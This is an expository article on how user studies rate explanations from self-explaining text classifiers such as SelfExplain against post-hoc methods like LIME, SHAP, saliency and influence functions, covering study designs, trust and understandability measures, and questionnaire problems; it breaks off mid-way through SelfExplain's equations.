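# How people rate explanations from self-explaining models and from standard explainable-AI methods

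## What the studies compare and what they ask people

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that develops ways to show people why an AI model produced a given output. Much of this work concerns classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as film reviews into "positive" or "negative". Developers train a classifier on examples that people have already labelled. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that turn an input into a probability for each category. A modern neural network has millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them why a particular review was classified as positive.

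Researchers explain a classifier's predictions in two main ways. Some apply a separate technique to the classifier after training, which produces a post-hoc explanation. Others build a self-explaining model, which outputs an explanation together with its prediction. Many authors call such models "interpretable by design", and some argue that their explanations are closer to what the model computes than post-hoc explanations are. To find out which kind of explanation serves people better, researchers often show volunteers both and ask for a judgement. The results depend on what the volunteers see and how the question is worded.

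Suppose a classifier gives this invented review an 80% probability of being positive: "The plot is thin, but the two leads make it a joy to watch."

### Explanations added after training

Attribution methods give each part of the input a score for its contribution to the prediction. Gradient saliency does this with calculus. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding, and a researcher can compute how the output would shift if those numbers changed slightly. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, score each word $t$ of a review as

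$$s(t) = -\nabla_{e(t)}\mathcal{L}\cdot e(t)$$

Here $e(t)$ is the word's embedding, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that falls as the probability of the predicted category rises. The gradient $\nabla_{e(t)}\mathcal{L}$ measures how sensitive the loss is to each number in the embedding. A word's score is positive if the word supports the prediction and negative if it counts against it.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, delete random sets of words from the text, run the classifier on each damaged copy and record what comes out. They then fit a much simpler model to the results, a weighted sum of the words present, by minimising

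$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's output on the damaged copy $z$, $g(z)$ is the weighted sum, and $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. A cap on the number of words keeps the result readable, and the fitted weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a limit: if the classifier behaves in a strongly non-linear way even close to the input, there may be no faithful explanation of this simple form.

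SHAP borrows its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the words as players and the model's output as the payoff. For a text of $M$ words, the score of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

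The sum runs over every set $S$ of the other words, and $f(S)$ is the output expected when only the words in $S$ are known. Suppose, for simplicity, that only "thin" and "joy" matter in the invented review. The probability of "positive" is 0.50 with neither word known, 0.90 with only "joy", 0.20 with only "thin", and 0.80 with both. Adding "joy" first raises the output by 0.40, and adding it second raises it by 0.60, so its score is the average, 0.50. By the same calculation, the score for "thin" is −0.20. The starting value and the two scores add up to 0.80, the actual output, and Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only additive scoring rule with this property and two others they consider desirable. Exact calculation takes a lot of computation because a fourteen-word sentence has 16,384 subsets of words, so in practice SHAP software approximates the scores.

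Influence functions explain a prediction by pointing to training examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took the technique from robust statistics and adapted it to modern models. It estimates how the prediction would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. In the notation of Han and colleagues, the influence of training example $i$ comes to

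$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\cdot H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_i$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on the training example, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss over the whole training set. A high positive value means that the model would be less confident in its prediction without that example. The mathematics guarantees accuracy only for a class of simple models to which neural networks do not belong, so Han and colleagues checked it by retraining. When they removed the tenth of the training sentences with the highest positive influence, confidence in the film-review predictions fell by 6.00% on average, against 1.67% when they removed a random tenth. Scoring 10,000 training sentences for one new sentence took about ten minutes on a graphics processor.

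### Explanations built into the model

Self-explaining models differ mainly in the unit they use for explanations. Some use phrases. Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021) built *SelfExplain*, a text classifier that scores whole phrases of the input and retrieves related phrases from its training data. They call these phrases "concepts", their term for any basic unit that people can interpret, from a word to an abstract idea.

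In image classification, "concept" usually has the narrower meaning of a named attribute, such as "striped chest". A concept bottleneck model first estimates which attributes are present, then computes the category from those estimates alone. A reader sees a list of attributes and can disagree with any of them. Other models compare the new input with prototypes, which are training examples or parts of them, and give explanations of the form "this is a sparrow because this patch looks like that patch of a known sparrow".

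Whether an explanation is built-in or post-hoc is separate from the unit it uses. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a seminar report on evaluating explanations, outlines a study of tumour images with an ordinary neural network and a concept bottleneck model as the two candidate models, and heat maps, concepts, past cases and prototypes as possible explanations. Post-hoc techniques such as influence functions can also present past cases. Still, in most published comparisons the type of model and the style of explanation change together.

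### One review, three displays

A volunteer judging explanations of the invented review might see any of the outputs below. These are also invented, and are tidier than real ones tend to be.

| Explanation | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Word heat map (gradient saliency, LIME or SHAP) | The full sentence, with "joy" in dark green, "watch" in pale green and "thin" in red |
| Influential training sentence (influence functions) | "A flimsy story, but the cast is a delight", labelled positive |
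| List of phrases (a self-explaining model) | "a joy to watch"; "the two leads" |

The heat map shows the evidence on both sides, but the reader has to assemble single words into a reason. Han and colleagues make a related complaint, that heat maps show which words mattered but not why. With the training sentence, the reader must guess which similarity mattered: the praise for the actors, the word "but", or the pattern of a complaint followed by a compliment. The phrases read most like a reason a person would give, but they leave out "thin".

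Film reviews are also an easy case. Han and colleagues found that saliency maps and influence functions gave compatible explanations of sentiment predictions but disagreed on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspect that highlighting single words helps most where single words indicate the answer, as "joy" does here. A ranking of methods on reviews may therefore not hold for other tasks.

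### Understandability, justification and trust

Three judgements recur in these comparisons: adequate justification, understandability and trust. Rajagopal and colleagues collected all three. They asked judges whether the explanation adequately justified the model's prediction, and told them to mark down irrelevant or incomplete explanations. Judges also picked the explanation they found more understandable and rated from 1 to 5 how much trust each explanation instilled.

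Understandability is the most ambiguous of the three, because a person can follow an explanation and still learn little about the model. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates understanding the explanation from understanding the model's behaviour. It cites an interview study in which most medical experts found the charts easy to read and could name the main factors, but did not understand the model. Respondents asked "which explanation is more understandable?" have to decide for themselves which sense is meant.

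A trust rating measures how much trust a person reports. Trustworthiness is whether the model or the explanation deserves that trust. Reliance is acting on the model's output, as when a doctor adopts its diagnosis, whether or not she reports trusting it. Stumpf and colleagues note that reliance can indicate trust but does not entail it. They suggest measuring reliance through, for example, how often people switch to the model's answer after first giving a different one. Reliance is appropriate when people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones, so a method that raises trust in both could make reliance less appropriate.

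It is also often unclear what people are being asked to trust. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave sensibly once it is in use. People can also trust an explanation itself, and Stumpf and colleagues doubt that laypeople distinguish the system from its individual explanations when they fill in a questionnaire.

Plausibility, or how convincing an explanation seems to a person, similarly differs from faithfulness, or how accurately it reports what produced the prediction. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training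 messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. The explanation is unconvincing as a justification, but it is useful because it shows that the classifier had learned a quirk of the data.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, produced the same conflict on purpose. They altered a simple classifier of handwritten digits, whose weights can be read directly, so that the top left pixel contributed most to the score of every digit. Because all the scores rose equally, accuracy stayed at 79.51%. A standard test of heat maps checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box drawn around the object. The result on this test fell from 100% to 0%, although the explanation described the model exactly both times. The opposite error is also possible, because a program that only traces the outlines in a picture will produce a convincing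 heat map for any model.

Someone who sees only a review, a prediction and an explanation can judge the explanation's plausibility. To judge its faithfulness, they would also need evidence about the model, such as how its output changes when the highlighted words are removed.

### Levels of evaluation and study designs

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels, and many later authors have adopted this scheme.

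- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users to work on the real task. Doctors make diagnoses with the system's help, or students use a homework-hint system and then sit a test.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps people but simplifies the task, so that laypeople can take part. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say what would have to change in the input for the output to change.
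- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and substitutes a formal measure, for instance how few features an explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the measure or the type of model.

Studies that compare explanations by people's ratings belong to the second level. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe having people choose between two explanations as a "basic face-validity test made quantitative". Simulatability tests, in which people predict the model's output, belong to the same level but have right and wrong answers. First-level studies are expensive, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, reports that researchers in that field rarely attempt them.

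Most rating studies use a Likert scale, a set of ordered options ranging, for example, from 1 for "no trust" to 5 for "complete trust". Researchers usually report the mean, which treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. A forced choice avoids that assumption but doesn't show how strong the preference is. If 70% of people choose the phrases over the heat map, they may find the phrases excellent, or they may find both poor and the phrases slightly better.

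Researchers must also decide whether each participant sees every kind of explanation (a within-subjects design) or only one (a between-subjects design). Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that slightly more than 55% used between-subjects designs, around 30% within-subjects designs and about 15% a mixture. A within-subjects design needs fewer people because each participant rates every method, so differences in how harshly people judge cancel out. This helps when participants are scarce. One study in the survey relied on five radiologists, while a between-subjects study with five conditions had 1,250 participants. However, participants in a within-subjects design judge each explanation against the others. A heat map that would look adequate alone may look crude beside a list of phrases, and the order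 of presentation can also affect their ratings.

### What user studies measure, and under what names

Two reviews from 2025 counted the criteria that researchers use. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues examined 82 studies of explanations in healthcare, from papers available in May 2024. Understanding was a criterion in 33 studies and trust in about 30 (the review gives a total of 31, but its breakdown adds up to 29). Task performance, meaning how well people did the job with the system's help, was a criterion in 23. The review lists only two studies that measured reliance and one that examined whether the explanation correctly described the model's reasoning.

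They also found that in 17 studies the only evidence of understanding was what participants said about themselves, although people tend to overestimate how well they understand things. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer. Only four of the 82 studies compared explanation methods with one another, so most of them cannot show whether one kind of explanation is better than another.

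Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles containing 121 user studies, in fields from film recommendation to fault diagnosis. Of the 126 quantitative measurements of explainability they counted, 14 were of usefulness, 14 of accuracy and fidelity, 10 of satisfaction, 10 of understandability and only 4 of trust. Trust's share was far lower than in the healthcare review, at least partly because Zhang and colleagues counted only trust in the explanation itself, not trust in the system as a whole.

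Researchers also use these labels differently. Under "accuracy and fidelity", Zhang and colleagues had to group measures of an explanation's fidelity with measures that the original researchers called reasonableness, acceptability and suitability. The last three are close to plausibility, so a reader could wrongly conclude from the heading that all 14 measurements tested faithfulness. One statement used to measure transparency was about understanding why the system had marked certain cells as suspicious, which another team would have counted as understandability. Simulatability appeared twice, and one of the questionnaire items asked participants whether they *believed* they could give an explanation like the system's, which doesn't test whether they can correctly predict an output.

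The seminar report by Stumpf and colleagues includes an early result from Timo Speith, who was reviewing attempts to classify evaluation methods. Across 160 publications, he had found nearly 250 proposed properties, many of them synonymous or overlapping. Two papers that report a gain in "understandability" may therefore have measured different things, and papers may also ask people nearly the same question but name the property differently.

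The older survey by Rong and colleagues shows that the choice of measure affects the results. They divide the criteria into trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of person and AI, and they separate reported understanding from tested understanding. They list 22 papers that asked participants whether they understood and 25 that tested them, with only nine doing both. Explanations generally improved people's sense of understanding, but the results were mixed when researchers tested that understanding, for instance by having participants predict the model's output.

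## Where the questions came from: a game character's reasons and ranked sentiment explanations

Rajagopal and colleagues reworded questions from earlier studies to ask their judges about justification, understandability and trust. One study asked people about the reasons a neural network generated for a video game character's moves. Another had graduate students rank explanations of film reviews and images by how much trust they inspired. Both studies tested post-hoc explanations, not self-explaining models, and they used "trust" and "understanding" in somewhat different senses from those a reader of the later comparisons might assume.

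### Reasons for a frog's moves

In the arcade game Frogger, the player steers a frog across a busy road and then over a river, hopping from log to log. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to write a reason for each hop in first-person, everyday English. They call these reasons rationales.

The training data came from 60 people who played a modified version of the game online. After every move, the game paused for ten seconds and turned on the microphone so the player could say why they had made it. Software transcribed the speech, and players could correct the text. This produced over 2,000 moves with reasons attached. The researchers then wrote out the state of the game as a string of symbols and added the frog's position, its latest move and the number of lives left. The network learned to turn that string into the player's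 sentence, much as a translation program turns French into English.

The network had two versions. The "focused-view" version received only the seven-by-seven grid of squares around the frog, which favours short reasons about immediate dangers. The "complete-view" version received the whole board, and its reasons tend to be longer and to concern events further ahead. For the same step to the right, the focused-view network produced a reason about cars to the left and in front, while the complete-view network's reason was that a more central position would leave more time to react to a car from either side.

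A network trained in this way learns what people say about moves. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that its rationales need not reveal how an agent really decided. They accept this in exchange for speed and language that non-experts can follow, and they suggest adding more technical explanations where people need them. In their experiments, human players made the moves and the network generated reasons for them. These reasons could not reflect a machine's decision process because no artificial agent had chosen the moves.

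Participants rated each reason on four statements.

| Judgement | Statement | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "This rationale makes me confident in the character's ability to perform [its] task." | Expected performance, from technology-acceptance and robot research |
| Human-likeness | "This rationale looks like it was made by a human." | Research on how sociable and human robots seem |
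| Adequate justification | "This rationale adequately justifies the action taken." | Quality of output, from technology-acceptance research |
| Understandability | "This rationale helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did." | Perceived ease of use, from technology-acceptance research |

Technology-acceptance research tries to explain why people adopt some technologies and not others. Its best-known theory, the Technology Acceptance Model, goes back to a 1989 paper by Fred Davis, who explained acceptance by how useful and easy to use people think a system is. Ehsan and colleagues found that they could not use such constructs unchanged, so they adapted them using preliminary tests and informal interviews.

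The questions' origins suit the study's purpose, which was to find out how people perceive a talking agent, but they suit a comparison of explanation methods less well. A manager who wants to know whether staff will use new software needs their impression of it, even if that impression is wrong. Someone who wants to know whether an explanation describes a model correctly needs more than an impression. The understandability statement can mislead here because it mentions the agent's behaviour and so seems to measure whether participants understood the agent, when they had no way to tell whether a reason was the real one.

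### What people rated, and against what

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 128 participants online and split them into two equal groups. Everyone watched five short videos, each showing one move (two up, one down, one left and one right). Each move came with three reasons, labeled with neutral letters.

- One came from the network. The first group saw focused-view reasons and the second group complete-view reasons.
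- One was a random choice from the reasons that players had given during data collection.
- One was the best human reason for that move, which three researchers had to agree on unanimously.

Each person rated four statements for each of three reasons across five videos, which made 60 ratings. The five-point scales ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and participants also had to explain their ratings in writing. The session took about 49 minutes. The study stopped at five moves because participants in a trial run had tired noticeably with more.

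Reasons from both versions of the network scored higher than the random reasons on all four statements (p < 0.001) but lower than the best human reasons. The random reasons were a weak baseline, as Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge. A reason drawn from elsewhere in the game may mention a log while the frog is still among the cars, so outscoring it shows only that the network's output was not nonsense. The human reasons were a much harder standard, and including them makes the result more informative.

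The written comments show what people had in mind when they answered. For adequate justification, they considered whether a reason fitted the scene and showed an understanding of the game's rules. They marked down irrelevant details, as Rajagopal and colleagues later instructed their own judges to do. For understandability, they again looked for a fit with the scene, but also for a reason they could relate to. One participant wondered, "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?" Someone who rates understandability this way is reporting agreement with the reason, which is much closer to plausibility than to understanding the agent.

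Ratings of human-likeness were even harder to interpret, because the same spelling mistake could raise one person's rating and lower another's. Some participants took mistakes as a sign of a human author, while others thought that only a human could write without errors. Rajagopal and colleagues did not include human-likeness among the three judgements they collected, and it has little bearing on whether an explanation is good.

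### The effect of a stronger rival

Both groups saw the same best human reasons and differed only in which version of the network they saw. People rated the human reasons lower beside complete-view reasons than beside focused-view ones (p < 0.001), which Ehsan and colleagues had not expected. They explain that participants probably rated the three reasons relative to one another, because all three were on the screen at once. Participants liked the complete-view reasons more than the focused-view ones, and the human reasons stood out less next to them.

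Another of their results fits this account. Average ratings across all the reasons hardly differed between the two groups (p = 0.79), although one group had seen the better-liked version of the network. If participants had judged each reason on its own, that version should have raised its group's average. The average was not detectably higher, presumably because that group rated the accompanying human reasons lower.

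The complete-view network came closer to the human standard than the focused-view network did (p = 0.005). Ehsan and colleagues attribute the narrower gap to the fall in the human ratings, so it does not measure how much better the network's reasons were. Scores from a side-by-side study therefore show how people ranked the explanations in that particular set, and are not comparable with scores from a study that used a different set.

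*From latent factors to language* (2025), a study of explanations for film recommendations, raises another objection. Asking people to compare explanations implies that some must be better than others, which makes it hard to tell whether any of them improves understanding or trust. The study therefore divided its 440 participants into separate groups. This is also closer to ordinary use, where people see only the kind of explanation that a developer has chosen.

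Direct comparison is still a fair way to find out which of two explanations people prefer, and Ehsan and colleagues used it in their second experiment. They showed 65 new participants the focused-view and complete-view reasons for the same moves and asked which style they preferred in three respects. The tallies cover 63 people.

| Question | Preferred focused-view | Preferred complete-view |
|---|---|---|
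| Which gives more confidence in the agent's ability? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a companion robot that had made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want from a robot that had done something unexpected but not wrong? | 18 | 45 |

All three differences were statistically significant. People liked the extra detail, even when the grammar was worse. They wrote that the complete-view agent seemed to plan ahead, and some expected it to make fewer mistakes. One participant argued that knowing the agent's plans would help people catch errors before they happened.

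That is a good argument for explanations that report real plans, but in this experiment both sets of reasons accompanied identical moves by human players, so neither "agent" could be more competent than the other. Participants inferred foresight from the wording, and 48 of 63 had more confidence in the "agent" with the longer reasons. The experiment is strong evidence that wording alone can change how capable a system seems, and the same could happen in any comparison of full phrases or sentences with coloured words.

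### Phrase trees and the trust ranking

The trust question comes from *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018), a paper on explaining how a classifier combines words. In the phrase "not very good", the word "good" is positive, "very" strengthens it, and "not" makes the whole phrase negative. An attribution method that gives each word one score cannot show these steps. The paper's technique, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), scores phrases as well as words and arranges them in a tree, with the single words at the bottom, "very good" above them with a strongly positive score, and "not very good" at the top with a negative one.

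To score a phrase $S$, the technique splits the model's output for a category, before its conversion into a probability, into two parts:

$$g(x)=\beta_S(x)+\gamma_S(x)$$

Here $\beta_S(x)$ is the contribution of the phrase and $\gamma_S(x)$ is everything else. The technique splits the input this way and carries the split through every layer of the network. When a layer multiplies its input by weights and adds a constant, the technique multiplies each part separately and divides the constant between them in proportion to their size. When a layer replaces negative numbers with zero, the technique applies that rule to the phrase's part and assigns the rest of the layer's output to the other part. The two parts therefore always add up to the layer's output, and the phrase's part at the last layer is the phrase's score.

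The tree grows from single words by adding neighbours. For each candidate word $i$ next to a phrase, the technique calculates how much the score would change:

$$\beta_{S\cup\{i\}}(x)-\beta_S(x)$$

It extends the phrases for which this number is highest and repeats the procedure until the tree covers the whole sentence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "good" scores 2, "very" 0 and "not" −1, while "very good" scores 3 and "not very good" scores −2. The three words add up to 1, so a reader who saw only their scores would expect a positive phrase. The tree shows that the phrase became negative when "not" was combined with "very good".

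It can also help locate a mistake. In one review that the classifier wrongly labeled positive, it had correctly scored praise for "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer complaint about the film as negative. The score became positive only when the classifier combined the two phrases, which a word heat map would not have shown.

Singh and colleagues tested the trees on eleven graduate students at their own university, all of whom had taken a machine learning class. They compared ACD with three other post-hoc techniques: the same phrase scores without the tree; Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based attribution method; and occlusion, which blanks out part of the input and records how far the output falls. The inputs were handwritten digits, photographs and sentences from film reviews.

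In the first test, the students had to identify the more accurate of two models. The researchers had made a weaker copy of each model by shuffling some of its weights, which reduced accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8% on the reviews, from 97.7% to 79.6% on the digits and from 42.8% to 32.3% on the photographs. Each question showed explanations of both models' predictions for two inputs. One model was right about the first input and the other about the second, so the students could not choose the model with more correct answers. Each student answered 36 questions, three for every combination of technique and material.

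On the reviews, students did better than guessing only with ACD and with the phrase scores without a tree. ACD was significantly better than Integrated Gradients and occlusion, but not than the plain phrase scores. On the digits, the four techniques performed similarly. On the photographs, only ACD beat guessing, and its lead over the other techniques was suggestive at best (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15). The study therefore gives reasonable evidence, for its small size, that phrase scores helped on reviews, but little evidence that the tree itself helped people choose.

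Later papers borrowed the second test, in which students saw the four techniques' explanations of a single prediction and ranked them by how much they made them trust the model. The students did this for nine predictions, three from each kind of material. On the photographs, ACD's average rank was 3.5, where 4 is the best possible. It ranked significantly above every other technique on the photographs and the reviews (p < 0.005), but on the digits it ranked significantly above only occlusion.

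These results are clearer than those of the first test, but they answer an easier question. Every explanation came from the more accurate model and described a correct prediction. The students also knew that the model was the better one, because the instructions included the sentence "Now, we show results only from the good model." Under these conditions, more trust always looks like an improvement. A technique would not rank lower for making a poor model or a wrong prediction look just as convincing. All four explanations also described the same prediction by the same model, so the differences in rank cannot reflect differences in how much the model deserved trust.

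On the reviews, the tree had no significant advantage over plain phrase scores when students had to find the better model, but it had a clear one when they ranked explanations by trust. With eleven students and three questions each, the first test could easily have missed a modest benefit, so the results do not prove that the extra trust was misplaced. But they do show why a trust ranking is a poor substitute for a test with right answers. A later chapter, *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021), presents the model-choosing test as a check on ACD and does not include the trust ranking.

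The ranking had a life of its own, however. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, took it over without the model-choosing test. They had found a flaw in ACD: the score it gives to a phrase still depends on the other words in the sentence, which makes it hard to say what a combination of two phrases adds. Their remedy is to average over many possible surroundings. For a phrase $p$, they want

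$$\phi(p)=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[s(x)-s(x\setminus p)\bigr]$$

where $s(x)$ is the classifier's output for a sentence $x$ that contains the phrase, and $s(x\setminus p)$ is the output once the phrase has gone. In practice they replace up to ten neighbouring words with alternatives from a language model, 20 times over, and average the results. One version of the technique, SOC, blanks out the phrase and records the change in output. The other, SCD, makes the same kind of correction inside the network.

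For film reviews, Jin and colleagues had people rank SOC, SCD, ACD and a variant of SHAP by how much they would trust the model. SOC ranked significantly above ACD (p < 0.05) and the SHAP variant (p < 0.001). For a second task, recognising relations such as "sibling of" between people in a text, SCD ranked highest, far above the older phrase scores (p < 0.000001). The paper does not report the number of participants.

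ACD ranked first in the earlier study but below SOC in the later one. Both results can hold, because a rank depends on which methods are compared, and the two studies used different classifiers. For the same reasons, ranks from separate studies cannot be put on one scale. Ranks, like forced choices between two explanations, also do not show how strong a preference is.

### Longer questionnaires

Psychologists usually measure something as complicated as trust by averaging people's answers to several statements about it. A single answer may reflect a misreading or a passing mood, and researchers have nothing to check it against. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, add that researchers tend to use each single question or home-made questionnaire in only one study, which makes results hard to compare. Both borrowed sets of questions have that weakness, and rewording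 them makes comparison even harder.

A single question is defensible when its subject is narrow. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people used AI advice to set an egg-cooking machine, then answered separate questions about whether they understood the advice and the machine. The study did not combine the answers because each question had one clear meaning. "Does this adequately justify the action?" may be narrow enough to use alone, but trust is too broad to measure with one question.

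The best-known alternative for explanations is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system, and the scale is meant for people who have already worked with it. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) presents a wider set of measures that also covers people's mental models of a system, curiosity, trust and reliance, and how well person and system perform together.

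*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reproduces the eight statements in a recent form. They cover whether the person understands how the model works and finds the explanations satisfactory, detailed enough, complete and useful for the intended goals. They also cover whether the explanations show how to use the model and how accurate it is, and help the person judge when to trust it and when not to. This last statement is a better measure than the ranking by Singh and colleagues because a person can agree with it after an explanation has exposed a bad model, though it still measures what people believe they can judge.

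The scale is also about the workings of a whole model, whereas the four Frogger statements are about one reason for one move. In a typical rating study, people look at a few predictions and never use the system, so they have little basis for saying whether an explanation suits their goals. For judging explanations without using the system, Hoffman and colleagues offer a separate checklist of what makes an explanation good, which they want independent researchers to fill in.

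Their evidence for the satisfaction scale was modest at first. Thirty-five people at a research meeting judged whether each draft statement was essential, useful or unnecessary. The researchers dropped a ninth statement, about irrelevant details, because many people found it confusing. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the statements and has a maximum of 1, was 0.86. Eight volunteers then used the scale to rate deliberately good and bad explanations of subjects such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, but with so few people the difference was not significant by the usual standard (the paper gives p < 0.08, though the test statistic printed beside it does not match). The bad explanations were sparse and partly wrong, which made them easy to tell from the good ones, so the scale may still be unable to distinguish between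 two competent explanation methods.

A later study that used the scale, *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), found an acceptable alpha of 0.746. But consistent answers do not show what the scale measures, because people who like an explanation may agree with every favourable statement about it.

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*. They asked 166 people to compare two kinds of explanation for a program that detects fake product reviews, on a five-point scale from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better". Separate sets of statements covered understandability, satisfaction, trust, support for decisions, persuasiveness and mental effort. Each set was internally consistent, with alphas from 0.71 to 0.88. But understandability correlated at 0.99 with satisfaction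 and at 0.97 with trust, where 1 would mean that the measures rose and fell together perfectly. Only mental effort correlated weakly with the other measures, at between 0.21 and 0.35.

The participants in effect gave the same answer to all five questions. Naveed and colleagues compare this to a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every specific judgement, and they treat any differences between the qualities as provisional. The side-by-side format may have contributed, since a person who has decided which explanation is better can answer nearly every question on that basis. Their result casts doubt on papers that present higher ratings for understandability, justification and trust as three separate successes, because all three ratings may reflect a single preference unless the researchers show that people answered the questions differently.

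Carefully worded questions can separate some judgements. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) covers the pieces of information that a model uses, such as a person's age or income. Its statements fell into two groups, one about whether people understand the information and how it is measured, and the other about whether it seems a sensible basis for the prediction. The groups correlated at 0.53 for numerical information and 0.66 for categorical information, so people could evidently understand a piece of information without thinking it belonged in the prediction. This distinction resembles the one between understandability and adequate justification, which suggests that those two can also be separated in principle.

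Trust and distrust seem to be two separate qualities, though researchers have treated them as one. Scharowski and colleagues tested the most widely used trust questionnaire, which contains seven statements about trust and five about distrust. Many researchers reverse the scores for the five distrust statements and average all twelve, assuming that distrust is simply low trust. In the study, 1,485 people watched videos of a self-driving car and a chatbot, one of which behaved well and the other badly. The bad chatbot said, for example, that the sky is brown. A model with separate scores for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a model with a single score, although it still missed one of the study's criteria for a good fit. The two scores were strongly but not perfectly correlated, at −0.70.

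Trust scores in that study were much higher for the systems that behaved well, so people's stated trust can reflect how trustworthy a system is when they have seen it succeed or fail. The students who ranked explanations for Singh and colleagues saw only successes in that part of the survey, and they could not record that an explanation had made them wary.

Even a questionnaire with several statements can miss what an explanation does for its users. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people practised solving puzzles with placebic explanations, with "actionable" explanations that contained information they could use, or with none. The people given actionable explanations later scored significantly higher on the puzzles than those given placebic ones, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or how much explanatory power they saw in the explanations.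 This null result does not prove that the groups felt the same, but the questionnaire alone would not have shown which explanations worked better.

The wording of such questionnaires may be part of the reason. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), which also concerns placebic and actionable explanations, measured satisfaction with an AI agent by averaging ratings of three statements. Two were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration with it, and only one mentioned its explanations.

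## SelfExplain: a text classifier that people rated above two standard methods

SelfExplain is a text classifier with two added layers. The local layer scores phrases in the input, and the global layer retrieves phrases from the training data. Rajagopal and colleagues presented it in November 2021 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They had 14 graduate students compare SelfExplain's explanations of how it classified film reviews with word heat maps and influential training sentences. The students preferred SelfExplain's explanations for justification, understandability and trust. How strong this evidence is depends on the size of the study and on how closely the phrases are tied to the prediction.

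### How SelfExplain makes a prediction

SelfExplain starts from a transformer, a type of neural network, already trained on large amounts of text. Rajagopal and colleagues used two, XLNet and RoBERTa. For each word of a sentence, the transformer outputs a vector $h_i$, a list of numbers that depends on both the word and the rest of the sentence.

A separate program, a parser, divides the sentence into grammatical phrases and arranges them in a tree. For the invented review "The plot is thin, but the two leads make it a joy to watch", the tree would contain "the plot", "the two leads", "a joy to watch" and "to watch", along with longer clauses. The phrases overlap because long ones contain short ones. SelfExplain treats each phrase $j$ in the tree as a concept and represents it by the average of its words' vectors:

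$$u_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i\in j}h_i$$

where $n_j$ is the number of words in the phrase. The whole sentence has its own summary vector, $u_S$, which comes directly from the transformer. The prediction depends on this vector alone:

$$l_Y=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_y\,g(u_S)+b_y\bigr)$$

Here $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero, $W_y$ and $b_y$ are learned weights, and softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The model predicts the category with the highest probability. An ordinary classifier ends in the same kind of linear layer. The formula includes neither the phrase scores nor the retrieved phrases.

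### The local layer scores phrases of the review

For each phrase, the local layer estimates what the output would be without it. It takes the difference between the phrase's vector and the sentence's, and turns the result into probabilities with weights of its own:

$$t_j=g(u_j)-g(u_S),\qquad s_j=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_v\,t_j+b_v\bigr)$$

The relevance of the phrase is a difference between two scores for the predicted category $c$:

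$$r_j=l_Y[c]-s_j[c]$$

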